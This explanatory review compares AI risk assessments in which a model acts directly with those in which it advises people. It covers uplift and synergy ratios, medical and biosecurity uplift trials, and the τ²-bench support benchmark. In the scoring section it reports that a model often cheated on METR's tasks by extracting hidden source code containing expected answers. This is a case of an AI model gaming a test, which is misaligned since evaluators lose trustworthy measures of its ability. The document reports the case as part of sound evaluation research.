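# Comparing AI that acts directly with AI that works through people in risk assessments

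## Who acts and who observes when an AI is assessed

Developers of large AI models and a few government institutes test new models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The results influence whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists what three companies have promised to look for. OpenAI tracks whether its models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats. Anthropic tracks whether its models "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google tracks whether its models help with serious cyberattacks.

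These promises are about helping a person, but in many tests the model operates a computer or laboratory machine itself, and no person does any of the work. Assessors therefore have two kinds of result, what people achieve with a model's advice and what the model achieves by acting, and these can differ widely for the same model. Understanding the difference requires knowing who carried out the steps in each test and who saw what happened.

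### The feedback loop

Practical work seldom succeeds at the first try, so it proceeds as a feedback loop in which someone proposes a step, carries it out, observes the result, reports it and revises the plan. A person working alone hardly needs to report anything, because whoever sees the result also plans the next step. Reporting becomes a separate step when a model gives the advice and a person does the work, since the person has to tell the model what happened.

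Suppose a calendar program on someone's laptop fails to start because its settings file names a folder that the owner has since renamed, and the owner asks a chatbot for help. If the model proposes the wrong step, such as reinstalling one of the program's components, the program stays broken even if the owner follows the instructions perfectly, and the new component may add a second fault. If the model correctly proposes changing the settings file, the owner may edit an old backup copy by mistake. The program then fails exactly as before, and the correct fix looks wrong. Or the owner edits the right file, and the program gets further but stops on a different error, a missing password. The owner sees the same red text and doesn't notice that the wording has changed. Even an owner who does notice may report only "doesn't work". The model then receives the same words whether the fix was wrong,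 the owner misapplied it, or it worked and exposed another fault. Even with the full error message, the model may drop the correct edit and go back to reinstalling, so the next cycle starts with a bad proposal.

*DigitalCoach* (2026) had models coach people through unfamiliar software. One model told a participant to click a button that did not exist, and kept repeating the instruction. The models did not point out mistakes unless someone asked.

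People also make mistakes, mostly when carrying out actions, and they usually notice. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) studied people and models playing the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives players no instructions. Across 144 human playthroughs, the researchers confirmed 136 cases where the actual input differed from the intended one, and the players corrected 134 of them. In 119 successful model runs, they confirmed only seven such slips but counted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked, 451 of which the models later corrected. The human count of wrong conclusions was 15, with 11 corrected. These figures can't be used to rank people against models, because the model runs were all successes and people thinking aloud do not voice every change of mind. They suggest that errors in the loop are common, and that a player who sees the screen immediately can correct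 most of them.

Errors are harder to repair when correction is delayed, because the model keeps acting on false information and the damage compounds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines "control lag" as the number of steps between detecting an anomaly and getting corrective information to the model. The definition concerns software, but a person who types up the morning's result in the evening creates the same lag.

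In direct execution, the model issues commands to software or a machine and receives the output without a person relaying it. The messages pass instead through the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model has access only to the part of the situation that the harness presents to it. Faults in the harness can be mistaken for faults in the model. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a full test run that was lost because the formatting example contained the label "you:", which the models copied into their replies, and the program that read the replies then rejected them. The study mainly examines a failure at the revising step, where small models often repeat a call that they have just seen fail, so prompt and accurate feedback does not guarantee a better plan.

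### The range of conditions

The table lists the main ways assessors have tried dividing up the loop of acting and observing, from no AI at all to a model controlling a machine. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a model can run commands without reaching outside systems. A simulated instrument is software that accepts an instrument's commands and returns computed readings instead of real ones.

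| Condition | Who acts | Who observes and reports | What assessors compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| People work without AI | People, using ordinary resources such as the internet | The same people | This is the baseline for the conditions with a model |
| A model advises by chat only | People, who may follow the advice or ignore it | The same people, who type or photograph what they see | People with the model against people without it |
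| Skilled staff carry out a model's plan | Technicians or scientists | The staff and their instruments | The model's plans against experts' plans or earlier results |
| A model runs a simulated instrument | The model | The simulation, which returns readings to the model | The model's result against a known answer, or against other models |
| A model runs software in a sandbox | The model | The computer, whose output comes back through the harness | Tasks completed, against other models or skilled people |
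| A model runs a real machine | The model, often with staff who load materials and step in | Sensors and instruments, sometimes staff | The physical result against what people achieve with the same equipment |

Chat-only advice and plans for skilled staff are both human-mediated conditions because a person carries out the model's suggestions, reports the results to it, or both. The last three rows are direct execution. A written exam does not fit any row of the table because the model answers questions and stops, so there is no cycle of acting and observing results.

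The rows are not ranked by realism. A sandbox can reproduce a computing task almost completely, since the real task also consists of typing commands. A simulated instrument gives the model just as much control but leaves out physical problems such as spilled samples and drifting sensors. Using skilled staff removes clumsy execution from the test, so a good outcome is evidence that the plan was good but little evidence of how well a novice would have carried it out.

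A person and an AI can also split acting and observing between them. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system in which a person performs fabrication steps while software watches, compares the expected action with the observed one and reports errors. The person still does the physical work but no longer has to do most of the reporting. In a customer-support setting, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) reports that models did markedly worse when they had to guide a simulated user than when they controlled all the tools themselves. The benchmark separates reasoning errors from communication errors.

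The assessor is also an observer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that staff must watch participants directly while they work, both for safety and to collect data. An assessor who sees only the finished product cannot tell whether the AI's advice was bad or the person misread it.

### Three conditions and two ratios

Vaccaro and colleagues object that existing safety benchmarks score a model's output in isolation. They also object that red teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, stops once the output appears, so it doesn't show whether anyone could act on that output or could have found as much with a search engine. They want assessors to measure uplift instead, which is how much better people do with a model than with ordinary resources.

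Their minimum design gives the same task to people alone, to the model alone, and to people with the model. People alone keep web search, documentation and whatever else they would normally have, because taking those away would make almost any model look very helpful. People with the model use the interface they would normally use. Without the model-alone condition, an assessor cannot tell from the scores whether participants questioned and improved the model's answer or just pasted it in.

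Write H for the performance of people alone, AI for the model alone, and HAI for people with the model. The uplift ratio is

U = HAI / H

and the synergy ratio is

S = HAI / max(H, AI),

where max(H, AI) means whichever of the two is larger. Take some invented figures. People alone complete a task 10% of the time, people with the model 30%, and the model alone 60%. Then U = 30/10 = 3, and S = 30/60 = 0.5.

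U measures the effect of access, and here giving people the model tripled their success rate. S measures how well the combination performs, and people with the model succeeded only half as often as the model did alone. They may have ignored good advice, run out of time or garbled their reports. An assessor who measured only U would report a threefold improvement and miss that the model could do the task 60% of the time without human help. That 60% matters in itself when assessing misuse, because an attacker can let the model work alone.

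In a wet lab, where people handle physical samples, a model without a robot can't do the work alone, so it automatically scores zero. Then max(H, AI) is H, and S equals U. A synergy ratio above 1 would then mean only that people did better with the model than without it, which U already measures.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend U partly because it has no units, so assessors can compare tasks with different measures. But a rise from 1% to 3% gives the same U as a rise from 30% to 90%. When U is calculated from success rates, it also can't exceed 1/H, so it is at most 2 for a task that half of people can already do, however good the model is. Subjective ratings are worse, because U then depends on how the scale is numbered. If an average score rises from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, U is 2, but if the same scale is numbered from 0 to 4, U is 3.

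When people alone score zero and people with the model score above zero, the ratio requires dividing by zero, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite. They call this a "novel-capability flag" because the model has enabled someone to do a task they could not do alone, which calls for the closest scrutiny. That reading is sound if the true success rate for people alone is zero, but in a small trial it may not be. If people alone would succeed 10% of the time, a group of ten still has about a 35% chance of producing no successes, and one lucky success in the other group then raises the flag. Publishing the three raw scores with their margins of error, as Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to do, protects against this mistake. S can still be finite when H is zero. With H at 0% and the other invented scores unchanged, S is still 0.5.

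Research on ordinary tasks usually finds the same pattern as the invented example, with U above 1 and S below 1. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to pool 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the comparisons could be used for the second figure, because most experiments never measure the AI alone. Results varied enormously between studies, the team's checks on the agents were small, and the pool consists of published work on tasks such as decisions and writing. Still, their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same two results in an almost entirely different set of studies, mostly of older kinds of AI.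 A disappointing result for people with a model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks ability.

### Other things that change along with who acts

Now suppose the 30% came from a trial in January and the 60% from a test in August. The difference may have causes other than the absence of a human, and some of these have large effects.

The model being assessed may be newer than the one tested in trials with people, because those trials can take months to plan, run and analyse, and companies release models faster than that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can also change during a trial, and advises researchers to pin the version. It also warns that members of the control group may secretly use AI, which raises H and shrinks U. The word "uplift" can cause confusion too, because according to the guidelines, OpenAI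 has occasionally used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, with no people involved.

A model tested alone may have a better harness than one a person uses. Someone typing into a chat window gets whatever harness the chat product has, while engineers may have tuned the test harness for weeks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the benchmark's organisers ran one OpenAI model in two harnesses. The best score was 62.7% in a plain harness where the model kept its own notes, and 99.9% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. No person took part in either condition, so human involvement can't explain the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

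How much the harness matters in general is disputed. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often accounts for at least as much variation in scores as the model does. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that across its benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. These claims can both be right, because averaging over many benchmarks lets a harness's gains on some cancel its losses on others. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found that whether a harness helps or hurts depends on the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found some benchmarks where changing only the harness could substantially alter which models looked best, and others where the ranking mostly held. The average therefore offers little reassurance when an assessor compares people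 using a model with the model alone, because the assessor has one particular model in one particular harness.

Time is another difference. *AutoDataBench* (2026) gave the same model the same 24 tasks with a limit of 45 minutes and then of 180 minutes, and its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The tasks involved writing exercises of suitable difficulty for another model. The only way to learn the difficulty was to try out a draft and adjust it, and more time allowed more rounds of this. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar effect for computing budgets. On its narrow cyber tasks, a twentyfold larger budget raised the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. On a set of health questions, raising the budget beyond the usual amount brought no improvement.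 AISI's explanation is that computing power helps most where the model can check its own work. This complicates comparisons with people, because direct execution provides those checks, so changing who acts also changes how much extra time helps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) accordingly asks assessors to control the budget and the test procedure when they compare generations of models.

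Differences in scoring can outweigh all other differences between assessments. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled human. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. The standard for success may differ just as widely between an expert grading a participant's written plan and a program checking whether a file appeared on a server.

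Results can still vary by chance after an assessor has fixed all of these. The survey of published trials by Vaccaro and colleagues lists two values of U for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, 2.1 from Anthropic's system card for that model and 1.5 from the card for its successors. They found no sample sizes for either trial, so a reader cannot judge whether the difference is more than noise.

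The trial guidelines propose a test for such claims. Each should fit into one sentence that states the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the study period. Someone could use the invented figures of 60% and 10% to claim that "the model is six times as good as an unaided person", but that claim fails this test. To fix it, an assessor would have to add the model version, the harness, the time limit and the scoring rule, and say whether the people worked under those same conditions.

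## Answering questions: a model alone and people using the same model

Two studies from February 2026 compared models alone, people using models and people without them on the same questions, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. One study used questions about everyday medical complaints, and the other used questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. In both, models alone mostly did better than people using them. People with a chatbot did no better on the medical questions than people without one, but people using models got more than three times as many biology questions right as people without them.

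### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each included some irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered. They then said which health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

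Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers merged their lists. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named anything on the merged list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group supplied 600 answers. To test the models alone, the researchers gave each model the full text of every scenario and the same two questions, 60 times per scenario.

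The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, a news report on the study, and chose the right service in about 43%. People with a chatbot were significantly worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing a service. For conditions, the uplift ratio U was at most 34.5/47, or 0.73, and the synergy ratio S was at most 0.38, even for the model that did worst alone. For the choice of service, U was about 1.

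Part of the gap on conditions may come from the scoring. An answer needed only one match to count as correct, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances than the participants, who named 1.33 on average. The question about services is a better comparison because it allowed only one answer. On that question, the models' average lead over the people using them was much smaller, about 12 percentage points, and the difference for Llama 3 was not statistically significant.

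### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for conditions on the doctors' list. This separates cases where the model never mentioned a relevant condition from cases where it mentioned one but the participant did not use it.

| Model | Relevant condition named when the model had the full scenario | Relevant condition named in conversation with a participant | Relevant condition in the participant's final answer |
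|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The models did worse in conversation partly because people left out information. The researchers closely read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message lacked information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

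Asking a patient questions, as a doctor would, seems to be a separate skill from knowing what to do with the answers, and models may be worse at it than doctors. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual psychiatric clinic, human experts scored 4.25 for the professionalism of their interviewing, compared with 3.72 for the best models. The best models scored higher for the appropriateness of treatment, at 3.48 compared with 2.96 for the experts.

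The models also mishandled information they did receive. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail.

More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added very little. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could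 be. One withheld details to test the model, and others noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

Giving the models more medical knowledge would probably not have helped these people much. Llama 3 was almost always right when it had the whole scenario, yet its users still did worse than people with a search engine. The models' exam results didn't predict how well users would do either. The researchers gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

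### Simulated patients and real ones

Recruiting a thousand people is slow and expensive, so assessors have a reason to simulate the user with a second model. Bean and colleagues tried this on their own experiment. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use lay language and not invent symptoms, then had it consult each of the three models. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

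The simulated patients' choices also varied less than real people's, who disagreed with each other when given the same scenario and the same model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right service in all ten conversations or a wrong one in all ten.

An assessor could correct for simulated scores that were uniformly too high, as long as the simulation still showed which scenarios people find hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a straight line to the real scores plotted against the simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between scenarios in the simulated scores matched a ten-point difference in the real ones. For the choice of service, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, with margins of error between 0.25 and 0.38. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. There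 were only ten scenarios per model and the margins are wide, but a slope of 1 lies outside all of them.

One likely reason is that models describe things differently from people. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) compared how people and models instruct a model to create a visual layout. People spread their description over several messages, while most of the models put all of it in the first, and teams that included a person produced layouts further from the target. The researchers also found it difficult to get models to write instructions the way people do. A simulated patient that put everything in its first message would rarely make the mistake found in 16 of the 30 medical conversations. The simulated users in technical-support benchmarks may have the same problem.

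### Novices with biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity to study 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. "Dual-use" knowledge serves both legitimate research and weapons, and "in silico" work is done on a computer. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly decided which of them got access to models.

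People had up to an hour and a half for most of the multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI access could use several models side by side, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They also had a Google tool that searches the web and writes long reports. The control group could use the internet, but with AI-written search summaries switched off.

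The headline result is that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, so it compares the odds of a correct answer and not the share of correct answers. If p₁ is accuracy with a model and p₀ is accuracy without,

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

Accuracy without models was about 5%, or odds of 0.053 (5 right answers for every 95 wrong). Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The researchers reported over 17%. U is therefore closer to 3.5 than to 4.16. That is still a large improvement, though people with models got more than four in five answers wrong.

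The gain varied a lot between task sets. The average score rose from 5.1% without models to 27.7% with them on a test of troubleshooting in virology, from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about handling human pathogens, and from 16.7% to 77.8% on one coding task. On the longest task, people with models scored lower than people without (53.4% against 58.2%), but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect a model would have helped most with finding that paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

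Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets where the researchers had expert scores. Experts averaged 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test. They did better than the novices on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3%. The novices' results are less alarming than they sound, because the novices had 90 minutes and a model, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models. The results don't show how novices would compare with experts who had the same time and models, which matters for misuse because trained biologists can use chatbots too.

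The models alone usually did even better than novices using them. They scored 49.2% on molecular biology, nearly twice the novices' score, and 60.5% against 42.2% on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research. S is therefore about 0.5 for molecular biology and 0.7 for LAB-Bench. The models got one prompt per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, several models to compare and the web. On the longest task, refusals counted as zero and two of the four models run alone refused most or all of the prompts, so the model-alone score reflects safeguards as well as ability.

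There were exceptions. On the pathogen test, novices with models and the average model alone both scored 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. They may be right, but this result is weak evidence that people and models do better together. It comes from 18 questions, with one participant for each. The questions were also public, a few participants found them posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on that set early.

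The novices scored lower than the models they were using, apparently because they could not reliably judge the models' answers. Most (83.1%) tried to check the answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking only helps someone who can recognise a mistake, and these participants had little basis for choosing between two confidently worded explanations of a failed experiment. On questions like these, a novice's best strategy may often have been to copy the model's answer.

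The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. An AI system labelled participants' written notes to produce this figure, so it measures how many people didn't mention a problem rather than how well the safeguards work.

### Why only one of the studies found uplift

The control group left much less room for improvement in the medical study than in the biology study. U could be at most 1/H, which was about 2.1 for naming medical conditions and about 20 for the biology questions. The medical scenarios covered familiar complaints that the NHS website explains in plain language, whereas a novice searching for help with a virology problem finds papers written for virologists. The lower ceiling explains a smaller gain in the medical study, but not why people with chatbots did worse than people without them.

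The form of the task probably explains more. In the medical study, people had to decide which parts of a scenario to mention, and over half of the sampled opening messages left out something important. In the biology study, participants had a written question, often with the possible answers listed, and could paste it into the chat. The labelling system recorded 80.5% of those with models as asking for a direct answer, and its instructions give pasting in the question as one example of this. A person who pastes the whole question gives the model all the information in it. When the answer is a choice among listed options, the person is also less likely to lose information from the model's reply.

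Time and pay also favoured the biology participants. Bean and colleagues paid each person a flat £2.25, so participants could earn more by finishing quickly and moving on to another study. The biology participants earned $28 or $50 an hour and had to submit their best guess every half hour. On most task sets, the scores of people with models kept rising as they worked, while the control group's scores hardly changed, so a shorter test would have shown less uplift. Neither study paid people for correct answers, and a worried patient or a determined attacker would care much more about the answer than either group of participants did.

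The two groups also differed in how much practice they had. The medical participants were a cross-section of the UK population and saw at most two scenarios each. Some of the biology participants had worked on testing models or writing prompts before. The ten who answered the written questions also made nearly 400 attempts, roughly 40 each, and had two months to learn what the models were good at. Most of the results on individual task sets come from these ten people, so those results may not apply to novices in general.

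Trials with medically trained users suggest that knowing the subject can help, though not reliably. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which findings are worth mentioning and can recognise a plausible diagnosis. Physicians can do the same, but a review in *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In two later trials, physicians improved with a model but still did not clearly outperform the model alone.

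The models also differed. The medical study ran from August to October 2024, while the biology participants had models released in 2025, several of which reason at length before answering. More knowledge could have improved the medical results only slightly, since the older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario. But a newer model might be better at asking for missing symptoms or making clear which of its suggestions is most likely. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across the two tasks, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgement.

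### Later tests of medical advice

A trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China comes closest to repeating the medical study with newer models. It enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Each participant read one of 48 short scenarios and guessed the cause and its urgency without help, then guessed again after using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models. Recording the first guess improves on the British design because it separates what people already knew from what the tool added. The researchers also tested models alone and 33 physicians on the same scenarios.

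The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes with a model or under three minutes with a search engine. Using different cutoffs to remove hurried participants could distort the comparison between the two groups. The trial's registry record, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), was last updated in November 2025 and contains no results.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, without human users. They were responding to a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study made the model choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and his co-authors gave the newer models 17 scenarios, both in that exam format and as messages like those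 a patient might write, and they blame the exam format for the failures. If they are right, testing a model alone can underestimate as well as overestimate the quality of the advice people receive. But patients didn't write these messages, so the experiment can't show whether people now leave out less information than they did in 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using those models will also do better.

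### What written answers leave out

Nobody in either study carried out a physical step. The medical participants chose an ambulance by clicking on it, and they were given a written description of their symptoms, which a real patient would have to notice first. The biology participants answered questions and wrote code, and any laboratory robots in the coding tasks were simulated. Both studies therefore measure how well information passes between a person and a model, but not how well the person then does the work.

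Adding the physical work could change the results in either direction. Participants mostly got no sign that an answer was wrong, so they had no reason to ask the model again. In a laboratory, they would see when an experiment failed, and a model that could interpret the failure might help more than it did with answering questions. But a novice can also carry out a good plan badly, or misread the result and report it wrongly.

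Misplaced confidence would also do more harm in a wet lab, where a mistake may use up a week and the only sample, than on a written test, where it loses a mark. When biology participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. An assessor can't turn 17% accuracy on written questions into a probability of finishing a laboratory project, so a trial that had novices do laboratory work matters a great deal.

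## Benchmarks that change only who can act

In the medical and biology studies, people using a model differed from the model alone in several ways, including how much time they had and how much of the question the model saw. A software benchmark can keep the task, model and scoring the same and change only who can carry out the steps. Barres and Dong built τ²-bench, released in June 2025, to do this with customer support. A customer's phone has one or more faults, and a model acting as the support agent has to get it working.

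The phone and the customer are both simulated. The phone is a small program with 30 commands, half for reading its settings and half for changing them. The customer is a second model, GPT-4.1, which can run those commands but is supposed to do so only when the support agent asks. The support agent has 13 commands of its own for the phone company's records. At the end, a program checks the state of the phone, such as whether it has a connection, so a correct diagnosis gets no credit if nobody acts on it.

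Barres and Dong combined basic faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks and picked 114 with a balanced mix of difficulty. The phone may have no service, or its mobile data or picture messages may fail. Software confirmed that the listed fix for each task works and that it fails if any step is left out. Each model attempted each task four times.

### One fault in three modes

In one task, a customer's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. Fixing only one of these problems doesn't bring back the signal.

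In guided mode, the benchmark's default, the model has to work through the customer. It finds his account and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. He runs a status command that returns ten readings, including that the SIM card is invalid, but he reports only the two the model asked about. He turns airplane mode off when told to, but still has no signal. As with the broken calendar program, the step was right but a second fault remains. The model then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells him to take it out and put it back. The signal returns.

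Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real-world scenarios*, the developer's own summary, describes a solo mode in which the model controls the phone as well as the company's records. The model starts with a written ticket that gives the customer's name and number, the problem, and what would count as fixing it. In John Smith's case, the model looked up his account and then ran the same four phone commands he had, in the same order, but it saw all ten readings itself, including the one about the SIM card.

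In known-plan mode, the model starts with the list of steps that will fix the phone. For this fault, the steps are turning off airplane mode and reseating the SIM card. The model still can't touch the phone, so it has to get the simulated customer to do both, and the customer is instructed to refuse if asked for several actions at once. Since the model doesn't have to diagnose the problem, a failure in this mode means it couldn't guide the customer through the steps, unless the simulated customer caused the failure.

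### What guiding the customer cost

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks in guided mode and 18 percentage points more in solo mode, or about 52%. o4-mini solved 42% in guided mode and 25 points more in solo mode, or about 67%. Both models therefore solved a little under two-thirds as many tasks when they had to work through someone else. That fraction resembles the synergy ratio S, except that the person is simulated. The benchmark can't give an uplift ratio, because a customer who acts only on request would fix nothing without a model.

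Both models scored higher when they knew the plan than in guided mode, and o4-mini gained more. So part of the difficulty was working out what to do, and part was getting the customer to do it. The two parts can't simply be added together, because a model that misdiagnoses a fault and also explains badly will still fail if only one of those problems is fixed. Known-plan mode also measures more than communication. When Barres and Dong gave the models a more detailed troubleshooting manual, scores rose slightly in the other two modes but fell in this one. They suspect the manual confused models that already had the plan.

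Solo mode also changes the information the model receives. The ticket includes details that the model would otherwise have to ask for, and the model reads the phone's output directly. The difference of 18 or 25 points between guided and solo mode therefore combines the effects of missing information and not having control. A fourth mode could separate them by letting the model see every reading while the customer still pressed the buttons. Comparing this mode with guided mode would show the effect of missing information, and comparing it with solo mode would show the effect of not having control.

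Solo mode led by about 30 to 40 points on tasks that needed few actions, and its lead shrank to less than 20 points as the number of actions grew. Barres and Dong take this as a hint that talking to the customer isn't the only bottleneck on long tasks. They are right, but the smaller lead doesn't mean that guiding someone gets easier as tasks get longer. Scores in guided mode were close to zero for tasks with more than seven actions, and the lead can't be larger than the solo score. Suppose a model scores 80% alone and 45% when guiding on short tasks, and 17% alone and 2% when guiding on long ones. The gap narrows from 35 points to 15, but guiding loses the model less than half of its successes on short tasks and almost 90% on long ones. An assessor interested in long projects should look at both the difference between the two scores and their ratio.

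### How good a stand-in the customer is

Two reviewers read each of 50 telecom conversations and found that the simulated customer had made a mistake in eight of them (16%). In three (6%), the mistake made the task impossible. In all eight, the customer agreed to a transfer to human support, then ended the conversation before the model could make the transfer. The error rate was 40% in the benchmark's shopping tasks and 47% in its airline tasks, where the customer can only talk. Giving the customer a phone with fixed commands seems to have reduced its mistakes.

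Solo mode has no customer, so these errors lower only the guided score. They occurred in three of 50 cases (6%), a rate that could explain up to a third of GPT-4.1's 18-point loss. But with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, so the errors could explain very little of the loss or most of it.

Apart from hanging up early, the simulated customer is unusually dependable. It is instructed not to invent results, and its commands work exactly as intended. A real customer could press the wrong button, but might also notice the SIM warning and mention it unprompted, or restart the phone before calling. It is therefore unclear whether real people would make the loss larger or smaller.

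Barres and Dong varied the customer's personality. Some tasks used a patient office administrator who gives detailed feedback, and others used an anxious retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. Models tended to do better with the administrator. With no personality description at all, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so a few lines of description evidently don't control the customer's skill in a simple way. Barres and Dong acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, where the expert has to work out how the novice understands the problem and adapt the explanation. That gap matters most when assessors want to know what a model could help an untrained person do.

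*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks from the benchmark's predecessor, in which customers only talk. Changing which model played the customer moved the support agent's success rate by up to 9 points, half as much as GPT-4.1 lost when it had to guide the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so, as with the simulated patients, no single correction would make the results accurate.

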